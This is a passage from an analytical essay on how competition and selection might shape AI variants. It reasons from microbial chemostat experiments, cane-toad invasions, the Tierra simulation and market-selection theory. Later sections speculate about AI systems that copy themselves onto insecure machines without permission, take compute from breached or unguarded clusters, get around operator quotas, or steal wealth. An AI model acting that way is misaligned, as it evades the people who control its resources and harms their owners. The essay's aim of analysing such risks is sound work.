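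His second example was human beings, who evolved affection, curiosity and anger at cheats under severe competition. Groups that cooperate can defeat individuals who don't, and Millidge argues that many of our values exist to make cooperation possible and to punish people who exploit it. Societies then turned these drives into abstract ideals such as justice and honour. He thinks competing AIs might develop something similar if no agent is stronger than all the others combined, trade benefits both sides, and agents meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved. The agents must also be unable to calculate the best moment for every betrayal, because general rules such as "do not steal" are useful mainly to agents that can't do this.

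Millidge acknowledges that AIs might not meet these conditions. Some might become far more powerful than the rest, or clever enough to do without general rules. But AIs might also cooperate better than people do, since they could share their internal states directly, inspect one another for deception, or even merge.

Several commenters objected that recognisable values need not be good ones. One compared such AIs to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements but do not matter for their own sake, so that a world containing only corporations would be dead. Another distinguished caring about somebody from cooperating because it is useful, which an agent will stop doing when circumstances change, as easily as a person switches to a better appointment calendar. A third pointed to how humans, who cooperate with those of similar power, have treated other species. Millidge replied that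 he claimed only that competition can produce goodness, not that it always does, and he agreed that cooperation among AIs might not include humans.

The most serious objection for a forecast is that affection and play may have helped our ancestors compete without being the best ways to compete. An AI that acquires more chips can run more copies of itself, and copies that share a goal may hardly need friendship to work together. Human evolution shows that competition can produce values like ours, but we can infer little from a single case about how often this would happen among agents that reproduce so differently.

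Millidge's point about diversity is stronger, because it bears directly on whether one value system would displace the rest. It applies less at the leading edge of Hanson's wave, where colonists use the same technology, hardly interact and all run the same race, which leaves little room for specialists. Farther back, where good oases are scarce and colonists get in one another's way, Hanson expects there might be analogues of parasites and predators. He also suggests that a very intense race could favour groups of colonists who cooperate closely, avoid aiming at the same oasis and keep outsiders away. Such groups would use the kind of cooperation Millidge describes to expand.

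## Fast and thrifty consumers in selection experiments

Nobody can test Hanson's predictions about space settlers, but biologists have watched types with different appetites compete in flasks, across northern Australia and in computer simulations. In the best of these experiments, they measured each type on its own and predicted the winner before the competition began. The predictions depended on how fast each type grows at a given resource level, not on how many greedy types are possible.

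Almost all the organisms in these studies take up whatever food they can and turn it into offspring, so they would count as expansionist if they were AI variants. The experiments therefore mostly compare expansionist organisms with each other, and only a few compare them with organisms that show anything like restraint.

### The least a winner can live on

Microbiologists often study competition in a *chemostat*, a stirred vessel. Fresh nutrient solution flows in at a steady rate, and the mixture, microbes included, flows out at the same rate. Suppose that one nutrient is scarce and that its concentration in the vessel is R. The microbes grow faster when there is more of it, up to a limit:

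growth rate = mR ÷ (K + R)

Here m is the maximum growth rate, and K is the concentration at which the microbes grow at half that rate. The outflow removes microbes at a loss rate D. The population grows if its growth rate exceeds D and shrinks if it falls short. Setting the two equal gives the break-even concentration, which ecologists call R*:

R* = KD ÷ (m − D)

If a species lives alone in the vessel and can survive there, the nutrient concentration settles at R*, as *Sensitivity and Bifurcation Analysis of a DAE Model* (2018) explains. When the concentration is above R*, the microbes multiply and eat more, which lowers it, and when it is below R*, their numbers fall and it recovers.

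When two species share the vessel, the one with the lower R* can keep growing at concentrations where the other shrinks, so it draws the nutrient down to its own R* and starves its rival. The ecologist David Tilman built a theory of competition on this rule. *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* describes the theory's practical advantage, which is that R* values measured in isolation predict which species will win when they meet. Mathematicians have proved the rule for any number of species in a chemostat, provided that their break-even levels differ. *A new proof of the competitive exclusion principle in the chemostat* (2017) gives one of the more recent proofs.

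As an invented example, suppose D is 0.2 per hour. A fast type has m = 1 and K = 1, so its R* is 0.25. A slow type has m = 0.5 and K = 0.1, so its R* is about 0.067. When the nutrient is plentiful, the fast type grows twice as quickly. The two grow at the same rate at a concentration of 0.8, and below that the slow type grows faster.

Suppose the fast type has grown alone in the vessel and lowered the nutrient concentration to 0.25. A few slow cells added then would grow at 0.36 per hour and wash out at 0.2, so their numbers would double about every four and a half hours. They could rise from one cell in a million to half the population in about four days. The fast type could not invade a vessel where the slow type had lowered the concentration to 0.067. It would grow at only about 0.06 per hour there, and a few fast cells would halve in number every five hours.

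The winner also depends on the loss rate. The table assumes that the incoming solution is rich enough for at least one type to survive.

| Loss rate per hour (D) | R* of the fast type | R* of the slow type | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.025 | Slow |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.067 | Slow |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.40 | Slow |
| 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.90 | Fast |
| 0.6 | 1.50 | Cannot survive | Fast |

When the outflow is rapid, every type has to grow quickly to keep its numbers up. The survivors never become numerous enough to make the nutrient very scarce, so the ability to grow at low nutrient levels is of little use.

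R* is both the lowest concentration a type can live on and the concentration it leaves for others, so the type that wins by needing the least also leaves the least. If the incoming solution has a concentration of 10, the fast type on its own leaves 0.25 and the slow type leaves 0.067. Both consume nearly everything, and the slow type consumes slightly more. A third type that stopped feeding whenever the concentration fell to 0.3, so that others had something left, would lose to either of them because it could not maintain its numbers at the concentrations they leave.

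### Bacteria and algae that followed the rule

Hansen and Hubbell tested the theory in 1980 with bacteria that competed for the amino acid tryptophan. In one trial, *Escherichia coli* competed with *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. *Determination of phage load and administration time*, a later modelling paper, reanalysed the trial and gives the growth rates. *Pseudomonas* had the higher maximum rate, 0.91 per hour against 0.81. But at the tryptophan concentration the experimenters supplied, 0.1 mg per litre, *E. coli* grew at 0.79 per hour and *Pseudomonas* at only 0.22.

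These growth rates imply that *Pseudomonas* needed about a hundred times as much tryptophan as *E. coli* to reach half its maximum rate. With a loss rate of 0.1 per hour, for example, R* would be about 0.0004 milligrams per litre for *E. coli* and 0.04 for *Pseudomonas*. The theory therefore predicts that *E. coli* would win at any loss rate it could survive.

*Pseudomonas* began with a large majority. Hansen and Hubbell reported a ratio of 200 to one, while the modelling paper gives about 265 to one, based on their graph. According to the modelling paper, *E. coli* overtook *Pseudomonas* after about nine hours and had eliminated it after about 60. The initial majority delayed the loss of *Pseudomonas* by only a few hours, as the share rule would suggest.

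Hansen and Hubbell also found that two bacteria with similar R* values for tryptophan could persist together. *Stable coexistence of equivalent nutrient competitors through niche differentiation* treats this as the classic example of a neutral contest, in which numbers should drift more or less at random. In its own experiments, though, two kinds of phytoplankton, *Cyanobium* and *Nannochloropsis*, had very similar R* values for phosphorus but settled into the same mixture whatever proportions they started in. The paper attributes this to their use of different parts of the light spectrum. The rule for a single resource can fail when the experimenter has overlooked a second one.

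The theory has nevertheless done fairly well in tests. *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* reports that about 75% of the tests in a review by Miller and colleagues supported its predictions, and that 23 of 25 phytoplankton studies provided strong support. The paper adds that much less is known about natural communities in changing conditions. *Mechanistic prediction of community composition across resource conditions and species richness* describes direct empirical studies of the wider approach as rare.

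In one of the successes, the winner changed with the environment. *Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient* reports an experiment with two algae that compete for silicate. Measurements of each alga on its own correctly predicted that *Asterionella* would displace *Synedra* below 20°C and the reverse above it. At 20°C the measured silicate requirements did not differ significantly, but *Synedra* won from every starting mixture, so an advantage too small to detect may still have decided the outcome.

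These studies measure the landscape, which the selection claim does not specify precisely. The experimenters know m and K for each type and D for the vessel, so they can work out which type grows faster at any concentration. They also know how the types change the landscape by eating, a feedback that Li, Liu and colleagues treat as central in *Modeling microbial metabolic trade-offs in a chemostat* (2020). In the worked example, the fast type is fitter in a fresh vessel but loses because its feeding makes food scarce, and the slow type does better under scarcity.

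### Speed against yield

The formula for R* leaves out *yield*, the number of cells a type makes from each gram of food. In a stirred vessel, a higher yield helps only if it also makes the cell grow faster, because any sugar a cell leaves uneaten is available to its neighbours. Yield and speed also tend to conflict. *Competing metabolic strategies in a multilevel selection model* explains that this trade-off is common among microbes and that, for the reactions that supply a cell's energy, it follows from thermodynamics. Roughly, a reaction runs faster if more of the food's energy goes into driving it forward, which leaves less for the cell to store.

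Pfeiffer, Schuster and Bonhoeffer modelled the resulting conflict in cells that make ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside them. Cells that make ATP quickly but wastefully can outcompete slower, more efficient cells when they share the same food, even though a population of wasteful cells gets less out of that food than a population of efficient ones would. The researchers argued that slow, high-yield metabolism is therefore a form of cooperation, which can evolve when the environment has enough spatial structure to keep wasteful cells away from the food that efficient cells leave unused.

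Baker's yeast is wasteful when it grows fast. *Metabolism at Evolutionary Optimal States* notes that it turns part of its glucose into ethanol, which gives it much less ATP than breaking that glucose down fully to carbon dioxide would. MacLean and Gudelj knocked out some of the yeast's sugar transporters to make a strain that avoids this, then competed it with ordinary yeast. The two strains coexisted or one drove out the other, depending on how the researchers arranged the environment in space and time.

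Some biologists think yeast ferments because ethanol poisons its competitors. But according to *An evolutionary perspective on the Crabtree effect*, laboratories and factories have long kept yeast without any other species, where poisoning competitors would serve no purpose, and there is no known case in which the yeast stopped fermenting. This suggests that fermentation has some other advantage. Speed is an obvious candidate, though the observation doesn't prove it.

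Bachmann and colleagues went further and got the thrifty type to win, using *Lactococcus lactis*, a bacterium that ferments milk. When glucose is plentiful, the ordinary strain makes two molecules of ATP per glucose molecule. A mutant that lacks one enzyme makes three, but its maximum growth rate is lower. According to the summary in *Double emulsions as a high-throughput enrichment and isolation platform for slower-growing microbes*, the slower, more efficient mutant became more common when the experimenters enclosed the two strains in separate droplets and repeatedly transferred them to new ones.

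In a shared flask, a cell that consumes glucose quickly leaves less for all the others, including those that use it more efficiently. When a droplet starts with a single cell, fast consumption leaves less only for that cell's own descendants. Once the glucose has run out in every droplet, the strain that made more cells per molecule of glucose contributes more cells to the next round, even if it grew more slowly.

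An invented example shows how the winner can depend on whether the two strains share their sugar. Suppose the fast strain doubles four times in the time the careful strain doubles three times, and the careful strain makes one and a half times as many cells from the same sugar. In a shared flask where the sugar lasts for just that long, the fast strain multiplies by 16 and the careful one by 8, so a fast strain that started at one in a thousand would reach half the population after about ten rounds. In private droplets, the careful strain gains on the fast one by a factor of 1.5 in each round and would climb from one in a thousand to half in about 17 rounds.

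The droplets need to start with so few cells that the two strains rarely share a droplet. The experimenter also has to wait until the thrifty cells have finished eating before transferring them. Otherwise, the fast strain will have made more cells by the time of the transfer and will win in the droplets as well.

The trade-off is not universal either. *"Ant" and "Grasshopper" Life-History Strategies in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* compared yeasts in media with different amounts of glucose. At glucose levels of 0.25% and 1%, yeasts that consumed glucose faster had lower yields (correlation −0.74). When the researchers included a richer medium, they could not detect a trade-off. *Niche-driven evolution of metabolic and life-history strategies in natural and domesticated populations* also found none at 15% glucose, where the yeast mainly ferments. There, one strain might be both faster and more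 efficient than another, and could then win in both flasks and droplets.

### Toads at an open frontier

A type can also win by getting to empty territory first. In 1935, people brought cane toads from Hawaii to northeastern Queensland to control insect pests. According to *Constructing an Invasion Machine*, the toads spread 1 to 15 kilometres a year in the decades after their release, but the front now crosses tropical Australia at 55 to 60 kilometres a year.

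*Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* (Shine, Alford and colleagues, 2021) combines 44 radio-tracking studies of 650 toads in total, from Hawaii, Australia and the species' native French Guiana. Toads in French Guiana, Hawaii and eastern Australia stay fairly close to home, but those that spread across the tropics increased their daily movement from about 20 metres to about 200. Captive-raised offspring inherit this tendency, which suggests that it evolved and is not just a response to local conditions.

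Shine and colleagues attribute the change to two processes. At the front there are few toads and plenty of food, so animals that breed quickly have an advantage. The second process is *spatial sorting*, in which the toads that travel farthest breed with one another because only they are at the front. Suppose half of a population moves one kilometre a year, the other half moves two, and all have the same number of young. After a year, the outermost kilometre contains only the far travellers, and their young set out from there. The trait takes over the front even though its carriers have no more offspring than other toads.

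The toads evolved to travel farther only where they had a large, continuous frontier. Queensland's toads came from Hawaiian stock, but toads in Hawaii did not evolve to travel farther. Shine and colleagues think this is because the islands had little empty habitat and their dry, patchy terrain made long journeys risky. In eastern Australia the front moves south by less than 10 kilometres a year, probably because of cold nights, and toads near it travel no farther per day than toads in areas settled long ago. The regions differ in many ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

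It can be hard to guess which traits make a good invader. *It is lonely at the front* found that the toads' legs became shorter relative to body size over much of the invasion, then longer again in the populations at the front, even though long legs are an obvious candidate for such a trait. The paper suggests that long legs help a toad leap away from a predator but may be poorly suited to slow travel over rough ground.

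The advantage of haste may disappear behind the front. The chemostat example follows a similar pattern. At a nutrient level of 10, the fast type grows at 0.91 per hour and the slow type at 0.5, so the fast type would fill any new vessel first. The slow type would later displace it. If new vessels kept opening, the fast type could survive indefinitely by moving to them, much as Hanson's front-runners do, while the slow type held most of the older ones.

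### Short programs and parasites in Tierra

Computer programs compete directly for processor time in Tierra, an artificial world that the biologist Thomas Ray built. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) treats processor time as the counterpart of energy and memory as the counterpart of space. In most runs the memory held 60,000 instructions. The system gave each program a slice of processor time in turn, introduced random errors and, when memory filled up, deleted the programs that were oldest or had made the most mistakes. Ray began with a single program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself.

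A shorter type soon appeared. If an error changes one particular bit, the ancestor locates its own end incorrectly and produces offspring of only 45 instructions. These lack the routine for copying, but they can run the routine in a neighbour's memory. Ray called them parasites, although they harm their hosts only by competing with them. Because they are shorter, they need less processor time to reproduce. They can't take over, because when hosts become rare, the parasites no longer find a copying routine nearby. They then fail to reproduce and die off, the hosts recover, and the cycle starts again.

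Later types exploited one another. Some 79-instruction programs resisted the parasites until a 51-instruction parasite evolved that could get around their resistance. An 80-instruction type, the same length as the original ancestor, could seize a parasite's processor and use it to copy itself, which drove the parasites extinct. The remaining population was rather uniform, and 61-instruction programs that could reproduce only next to others like themselves spread through it. Cheaters of 27 instructions then inserted themselves between these neighbours and captured their processor time. Each type's success depended on what the other types did, so none was fittest in general.

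Parasites also kept other types alive. Ray switched off mutation and put 20 host programs of different sizes together. After 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest sizes remained. When he repeated the run with a parasite added, 16 sizes remained after 35 million instructions, including the parasite.

Programs that did not rely on other programs also became shorter. The smallest that Ray reports in *Evolutionary Optimization* had 22 instructions and copied itself in 146 processor cycles, while the ancestor needed 839. In other runs with the same settings, programs stopped shrinking at 27 or 30 instructions, so selection did not always produce the best program available.

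In Tierra, the rule for sharing out processor time determined whether selection favoured short programs. Ray explains in *Complex Structures* that if every program gets an equal share, selection strongly favours small size, because a short program has fewer instructions to copy. Making the share proportional to a program's length removed this advantage. In long runs under that rule, programs stayed near 80 instructions in length until between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions had been executed, then jumped to lengths of about 400 to 800. When Ray gave long programs more than a proportional share, programs usually grew into the upper hundreds of instructions, and in one run they exceeded 23,000. Similarly, the payment scheme determined whether terse agents won in the markets that Pilgrim and colleagues built.

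One of Ray's programs comes closer than the others to resource-seeking in the sense that matters for AI. It evolved a way to double its share of the common pool of processor time. This added three cycles to each pass through its copying loop, and each pass copied three instructions, so the program used six cycles per instruction instead of five. But because it received twice the usual share, the effective figure was only three. In this case selection favoured acquiring more of the resource over using it sparingly, which was possible because Tierra's operating system let a program obtain more than its share.

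### Competing for computing power

Scarcity carries over to AI more easily than the other features that decided these contests. AI systems need computing power, which is limited at any moment. In a market, the rental price of a processor corresponds to the nutrient level, except that a high price means scarcity. R* corresponds to the highest price that a variant can pay and still break even.

Suppose variant A earns $3 from each hour of processor time and variant B earns $4. A doubles its fleet every month as long as it makes a profit, while B adds only a tenth. When processors rent for $2 an hour, A spreads much faster. Once the two have rented every available processor, they bid up the price. Above $3, A loses money on each processor and has to give some up, and B can take them over. This suggests that eagerness to expand is by itself a poor predictor of success in a crowded market, because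 earnings per processor decide which variant remains when processors are expensive. It doesn't show that restraint wins, since a variant that earned $4 and expanded as quickly as A would do better still.

The loss rate corresponds to how often people retire systems. If they replace everything every few months, even efficient variants need to spread quickly to survive, as in the lower rows of the table of loss rates. People can also retire some variants more often than others. The R* rule still applies if each type has its own loss rate. In the earlier example, doubling only the slow type's loss rate to 0.4 raises its R* from 0.067 to 0.40, so the fast type, with an R* of 0.25, wins. In a breeder scenario, people could therefore reverse the result of competition for computing power without changing how well any variant uses it.

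Mixing is harder to apply to AI systems. All the cells in a flask draw on the same sugar, so when one cell wastes it, the others bear most of the loss. But a company that rents processors pays for every hour its AI system uses. Metering therefore works somewhat like the droplets, because a variant that gets more done with an hour of processor time keeps the benefit, and one that wastes the hour bears the loss. Free or poorly guarded computing power, such as a shared cluster without quotas or other people's machines that an AI has broken into, is more like the flask. A variant that grabbed as much as it could would have the advantage there, however inefficiently it used what it took.

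Separate budgets protect efficient variants only while they stay separate. In the droplet experiment, the cells could not leave until the experimenters released them, but software can move between companies in seconds. If a wasteful variant can spend a careful firm's budget, it competes with the firm's efficient variant for the same resources, as cells do in a shared flask. The budgets must also last long enough for efficiency to become an advantage. Investors who judged every project after a month might select for speed, like an experimenter who empties the droplets too early.

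A frontier exists whenever computing power becomes available faster than existing users can fill it. New data centres create one kind of frontier, but their owners decide which variants can run there, so a variant can't settle there just by arriving first. Insecure computers on the internet are closer to the toads' tropics, because in an ecosystem scenario a self-copying AI could occupy them without permission. But they may also resemble Hawaii, since machines differ and owners can fix security flaws. Cane toads needed decades and a continuous stretch of suitable land to evolve their speed. Software could go through many generations much sooner, but that would matter little if it could enter only a few scattered machines.

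Tierra is the most direct comparison, because its inhabitants were programs and the resource was processor time. It is also an extreme case, since the programs used processor time to copy themselves without anyone's approval and did no work for anybody else. Ray kept Tierra inside a simulated computer partly because evolving machine code that ran on real computers might be hard to eradicate. Current AI systems mostly run on machines where an operator's software allocates processor time, as Ray's did. An operator who gives the most time to whichever program requests the most will favour programs that request more. Fixed quotas will favour programs that do the most within them, unless programs find a way around the quota, as Ray's program with the double share did.

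## Investors competing for wealth

Economists have asked which traders in a financial market will end up with the wealth, and their answers follow mathematically from stated assumptions. The reasoning began with firms. In 1950 Armen Alchian wrote that a firm need only do better than its actual competitors, and that its motives make no difference. In 1953 Milton Friedman argued that firms that act as if they maximise profits will prosper and expand, even if they act that way by accident. Other economists applied the same reasoning to investors, and expected good forecasters to take wealth from bad ones. Lawrence Blume and David Easley named this the *market selection hypothesis* and worked out when it holds, as they recount in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008).

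### Rules for saving and betting

In Blume and Easley's 1992 model, traders buy *Arrow securities*, each of which pays one unit if a particular event happens in the next period and nothing otherwise. A trader's savings rule sets the fraction of their wealth to invest instead of consume, and their portfolio rule divides that investment among the securities. These rules need not serve any goal.

If one trader's rules always give the highest expected growth rate of wealth share, that trader eventually owns everything. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes how a trader can achieve this by saving at least as large a fraction of wealth as anyone else and dividing investments among events in proportion to their true probabilities. This portfolio rule maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which is similar to the measure of fitness for AI lineages whose copies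 share a risk.

Suppose it rains on 70% of days. One trader knows this, while another thinks the chance is 50%. They start with equal wealth, save the same fraction, and each bet on rain in proportion to their own estimate. The price of the rain security is then the average of their estimates weighted by wealth, or 0.6. After a rainy day, the accurate trader's share of the wealth rises from 50% to 0.5 × 0.7 ÷ 0.6, or about 58%. After a dry day, it falls to 37.5%. Over many days, the ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the other's grows by an average of about 8.6% a day. At that rate, an accurate trader who started with a thousandth of the wealth would have half of it in about 84 days.

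This is the share rule again, and here the comparison with Bayesian updating is exact, with the trader's forecasting record as the evidence.

Neither rationality nor accurate forecasting guarantees that a trader survives. A rational trader may choose a portfolio that grows more slowly and lose to traders whose rules no rational person would adopt. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, notes that if all traders save at the same rate but none maximises the expected logarithm, the most prosperous may not be the best forecasters. Bottazzi and Dindo (2013), in *Selection in asset markets*, find that the best-informed trader wins when everyone consumes at the same rate and invests constant fractions of wealth in each asset, but they report a "bad message" about other investment rules.

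### The survival index

Sandroni replaced the fixed rules with preferences, as did Blume and Easley (2006) in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*. Their traders live forever and choose how much to save and what to buy to maximize their expected utility from consumption. They discount later utility by a *discount factor* β, as the agents in the theorems about power discounted later reward. A patient trader has a β close to 1.

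Two further assumptions matter. Markets are *complete*, which means that traders can bet on or insure against every possible event. Total wealth is *bounded*, which means that the goods available in each period stay between two fixed limits. When the same kind of random event recurs independently in every period, a trader's fate depends on one number:

survival index = log β − I

I is the *relative entropy* of the trader's beliefs, a measure of how far they diverge from the truth:

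I = sum over all events of p × log(p ÷ q)

Here p is an event's true probability, q is the probability the trader gives it, and the logarithms are natural. I is zero if the trader's beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. A trader whose index is lower than another trader's vanishes, meaning that their consumption shrinks towards zero.

In the invented examples below, traders bet on a fair coin in each period.

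| Discount factor | Believed chance of heads | Belief error (I) | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60% | 0.020 | −0.030 |
| 0.98 | 50% | 0 | −0.020 |
| 0.99 | 55% | 0.005 | −0.015 |
| 0.95 | 50% | 0 | −0.051 |

If only the first two traders compete, the second ends up with the wealth despite being less patient. Raising the discount factor from 0.98 to 0.99 adds about 0.010 to the index, which makes up for a belief error of that size but not for one of 0.020. The third trader would beat both, because a small error lowers the index by less than the extra patience raises it. The fourth would lose to all the others, even though its beliefs are perfectly accurate.

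### Why attitude to risk drops out

The index does not mention risk, although traders who dislike risk choose different portfolios from traders who don't mind it. The reason lies in how trade works when markets are complete. Traders keep exchanging claims until no exchange could benefit both sides. At that point, for any two traders A and B,

A's marginal utility ÷ B's marginal utility = constant × (B's β ÷ A's β)ᵗ × (probability B gave to the events so far ÷ probability A gave to them)

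*Marginal utility* is the value to a trader of one more unit of consumption. Attitude to risk affects how marginal utility changes with consumption, so it appears only on the left side. The right side depends only on patience and beliefs. If A has the lower index, the right side eventually grows without limit, so the left side must too.

This requires A's marginal utility to grow without limit. B's marginal utility can't fall toward zero instead, because B would have to consume more and more without limit, and total wealth is bounded. Blume and Easley assume that marginal utility grows without limit only as consumption approaches zero, so A's consumption must approach zero.

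Attitude to risk still affects how quickly A vanishes. Economists measure it with the coefficient of *relative risk aversion*, γ, which is roughly the percentage by which marginal utility falls when consumption rises by 1%. In a contest between the first two traders in the table, the loser's consumption would eventually halve about every 68 periods if γ is 1 and about every 270 if γ is 4, so it goes to zero in both cases.

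The losing trader agrees to every trade. An impatient trader gives up later consumption to have more now, and a mistaken one sells claims on events whose probability they underestimate. Blume and Easley explain that each trader is willing to give up everything in futures they consider impossible. Over an infinite sequence, a trader with the wrong fixed probabilities considers the actual future impossible. The result holds even if the losing trader receives a wage in every period, because they will eventually have promised nearly all of it to others.

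### Patience and the desire for more

Among equally accurate traders, then, selection favours patience, and even a tiny difference in patience is enough in the long run. The discount factor measures how willing a trader is to wait, so this result doesn't show that wealth goes to whoever wants it most. Multiplying a trader's utility function by a thousand would make the trader value each unit of consumption a thousand times as much, but the trader would make the same choices. A trader who craves consumption now would do worse than one with modest wants and a long horizon.

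A patient trader does reinvest a great deal, though, like an expansionist variant. The growth-only agents in the argument about space are the limiting case, since they consume nothing. Under the 1992 rules, such an agent would gain about 1% per period on an equally accurate rival that consumed 1% of its wealth. But a foundation that saved everything to help people in ten thousand years would do equally well until it began to spend. And a growth-only agent that thought a fair coin landed heads 60% of the time would lose to an accurate trader that consumed 1% of its wealth, because the false belief lowers the agent's growth rate by 0.020 per period, while consumption lowers the trader's by only 0.010.

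"Consumption" here means any spending that brings no financial return. An AI that spends its profits on paperclips is consuming them, and so is one that gives them to charity. The theory predicts that wealth will accumulate with investors who consume little and forecast well, but it doesn't predict what they will want the wealth for.

Wanting profit doesn't guarantee survival either. Blume and Easley cite work by Dutta and Radner on firms that maximise the expected discounted value of the dividends they pay. Such a firm caps the earnings it keeps, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it, and this almost surely happens in finite time. Firms that follow other rules can have some chance of surviving forever, which suggests that selection favours retaining earnings more than it favours maximising profit.

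### Growth brings back appetite

Thrift and appetite are not fully separate when the economy grows. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, analysed a model in which some investors are wrong about the economy's average growth rate. An investor's survival in this model depends on relative risk aversion as well as on patience and accuracy. If investors' preferences differ even slightly, one whose beliefs are persistently and substantially wrong can come to dominate the market.

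Blume and Easley derive a similar index for traders with a constant γ. If the economy grows at a steady rate g, the index becomes

log β − I + (1 − γ)g

Suppose growth is 2% per period and γ is 1 for the first trader in the table and 2 for the second. The first still scores about −0.030, but the second drops from −0.020 to −0.040, so the trader with wrong beliefs now wins.

γ would matter in the same way if the economy grew with no uncertainty, so Blume and Easley warn against concluding that the market rewards taking risks. A trader with a high γ gets much less from each extra unit as consumption rises, and so prefers to consume more now when expecting to be richer later. A trader with a low γ still values additional units when rich, and so keeps saving.

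A low γ is quite close to a desire for ever more resources. An AI that valued its millionth paperclip almost as much as its first would have a low γ, and in a growing economy it would have an advantage over an equally patient and accurate AI that was nearly satisfied with a thousand. The effect could be large if AI made the economy grow much faster. At 30% growth per period, lowering γ from 2 to 1 adds about 0.26 to the index, many times what a trader gains by raising β from 0.98 to 0.99. The advantage would disappear if growth stopped and reverse if the economy shrank. So this theory gives the expansionist forecast some support, but only for periods of growth and if other things are equal.

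### When traders cannot bet against each other

The result can also fail if markets are incomplete. Blume and Easley construct an example with two equally patient traders who buy an asset from a third. One correctly believes the asset doubles their money every period, while the other believes it triples their money. With the preferences in the example, the accurate trader saves a quarter of their wealth each period and the optimist saves three eighths. The accurate trader's share of the two traders' combined wealth falls from half at the first date to about 16% at the fifth and 2.5% at the tenth.

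The accurate trader would like to bet that the return will not be three, but no available security allows that bet. In a more complicated version of the example, adding a security completes the markets, and the optimist vanishes instead.

This failure is relevant to AI because it favours expansionist variants that overestimate the return on growth. Such a variant would reinvest more than a rival with a more accurate estimate, and could displace it because of that mistake.

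### Centuries or decades

When all investors have the same preferences, those with incorrect beliefs lose in the limit, but Yan's calibrations show that the process is "excessively slow". Selection can also be slow for the first two traders in the table. If they start with equal wealth, have a γ of 1, face no growth and bet once a year, the winner needs about 450 years to reach 99% of the wealth.

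Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden (2013), in *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy*, found that selection is much faster when investors can hold many assets than in earlier single-asset models, where irrational investors underperform only modestly. In their calibration, an investor who misjudges expected returns by 20% loses almost 95% of their wealth in about 25 years, or roughly 11% a year.

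One reason to expect such a difference is that errors on independent bets add up. A trader who thinks a fair coin lands heads 51% of the time has a belief error of 0.0002 per toss. At one toss a year, this error would matter far less than patience, but at about 51 tosses a year it would cancel the advantage of an annual discount factor of 0.99 over one of 0.98. Among AI agents that traded thousands of times a day, accuracy might therefore determine which ones gained wealth long before patience made any difference.

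Investors who lose their wealth also don't necessarily lose their influence. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2003) shows that irrational traders can significantly affect prices even when their wealth has become negligible.

### AI agents as owners

If AI agents invested their own assets, the theory's assumption that traders live forever would fit them better than it fits people. But the theory also assumes that each trader's patience never changes, and a developer could change an agent's patience with an update. If an AI only managed money for someone else, its skill at forecasting would still make the account grow, but its patience would be irrelevant because the owner would decide how much to withdraw.

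Forecasting skill may also be easy to copy. Blume and Easley leave out learning from other traders, partly because they think it may be much slower than trading in well-developed financial markets. Such learning could be fast with AI, since a firm can buy access to the model its most successful competitor uses. If every trader used equally good forecasts, patience alone would decide the outcome in a bounded economy with complete markets. Whether selection acts mainly on accuracy or on patience therefore depends on how long a good forecaster can keep its methods to itself.

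Theft would change the result more fundamentally, because the theory assumes that wealth changes hands only through voluntary trade. Suppose an AI steals 1% of everyone else's wealth in each period. If it starts with a thousandth of all wealth, it gains about ten times its own wealth in the first period. Even when it holds half of all wealth, it gains about 2% per period relative to the others, which is twice the gap between the first two traders in the table. It could be impatient and a poor forecaster and still win, unless its victims could protect themselves or get their property back. A disposition to seize resources would then be an advantage in itself, which it is not in a market with secure property.

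Taxes could work in the other direction. A tax that takes the same percentage of everybody's wealth leaves the ratios between traders unchanged, provided it doesn't affect some traders' saving more than others'. But if the winner in that pair of traders paid about 1% more per period than the loser, it would lose its advantage. A government could also distribute the revenue as an equal income to everyone. If markets were complete, this wouldn't protect the impatient, because they could sell the income in advance, just as the losing trader promises away future wages. It would protect them only if such sales were legally unenforceable, which would make the markets deliberately incomplete.

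Ownership can also change without a sale, such as when an owner dies, a court confiscates assets or a company replaces one model with another. Farmer and Bouchaud (2020), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality*, present a model in which agents are occasionally replaced. Their model also has no fixed truth for beliefs to match, because the probability of the signal that agents bet on depends on public opinion. Large AI investors might similarly affect the events they bet on.

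Turnover could greatly affect how much wealth patient owners end up with. Suppose their wealth grows 1% more per period than other owners' wealth, but in each period some fraction of all wealth passes to new owners, of whom only one in a thousand is patient. If that fraction is 0.5%, patient owners end up with about half of the wealth. If it is 2% and they start with less than about 0.2% of the wealth, they never hold more than that, because they lose wealth to new owners faster than their patience can build it up.

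## A model of AI lineages that depend on people

In the theory of market selection, traders keep their wealth if they are patient and forecast well, and they don't need anyone to repair them. AI systems, however, currently depend on people for electricity, hardware and repairs, so a variant's growth also depends on how people treat it. The financial economist Andrew Lo and his colleague Chaoyi Zhao built this dependence into a fitness function in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a paper dated November 2026. Their model predicts how much of its effort the fastest-growing variant will devote to helping people. The answer depends on the model's parameter values: with some, that variant devotes no effort to people, while with others a variant has to help people in order to win.

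### Helping people or making copies

In the model, a *lineage* is a set of AI copies with the same heritable policy, such as a model family. Time passes in cycles of training and deployment, which Lo and Zhao assume last between three months and a year.

In each cycle, every copy takes one of two actions. A *self-directed* copy puts all the resources it earns into making more copies. An *aligned* copy spends a fraction c of them on a service to people, such as public health or infrastructure upkeep. "Aligned" here describes only what a copy does, not its goals. A lineage's type is f, the share of its copies that take the aligned action. A lineage in which every copy is self-directed is about as expansionist as a variant can be.

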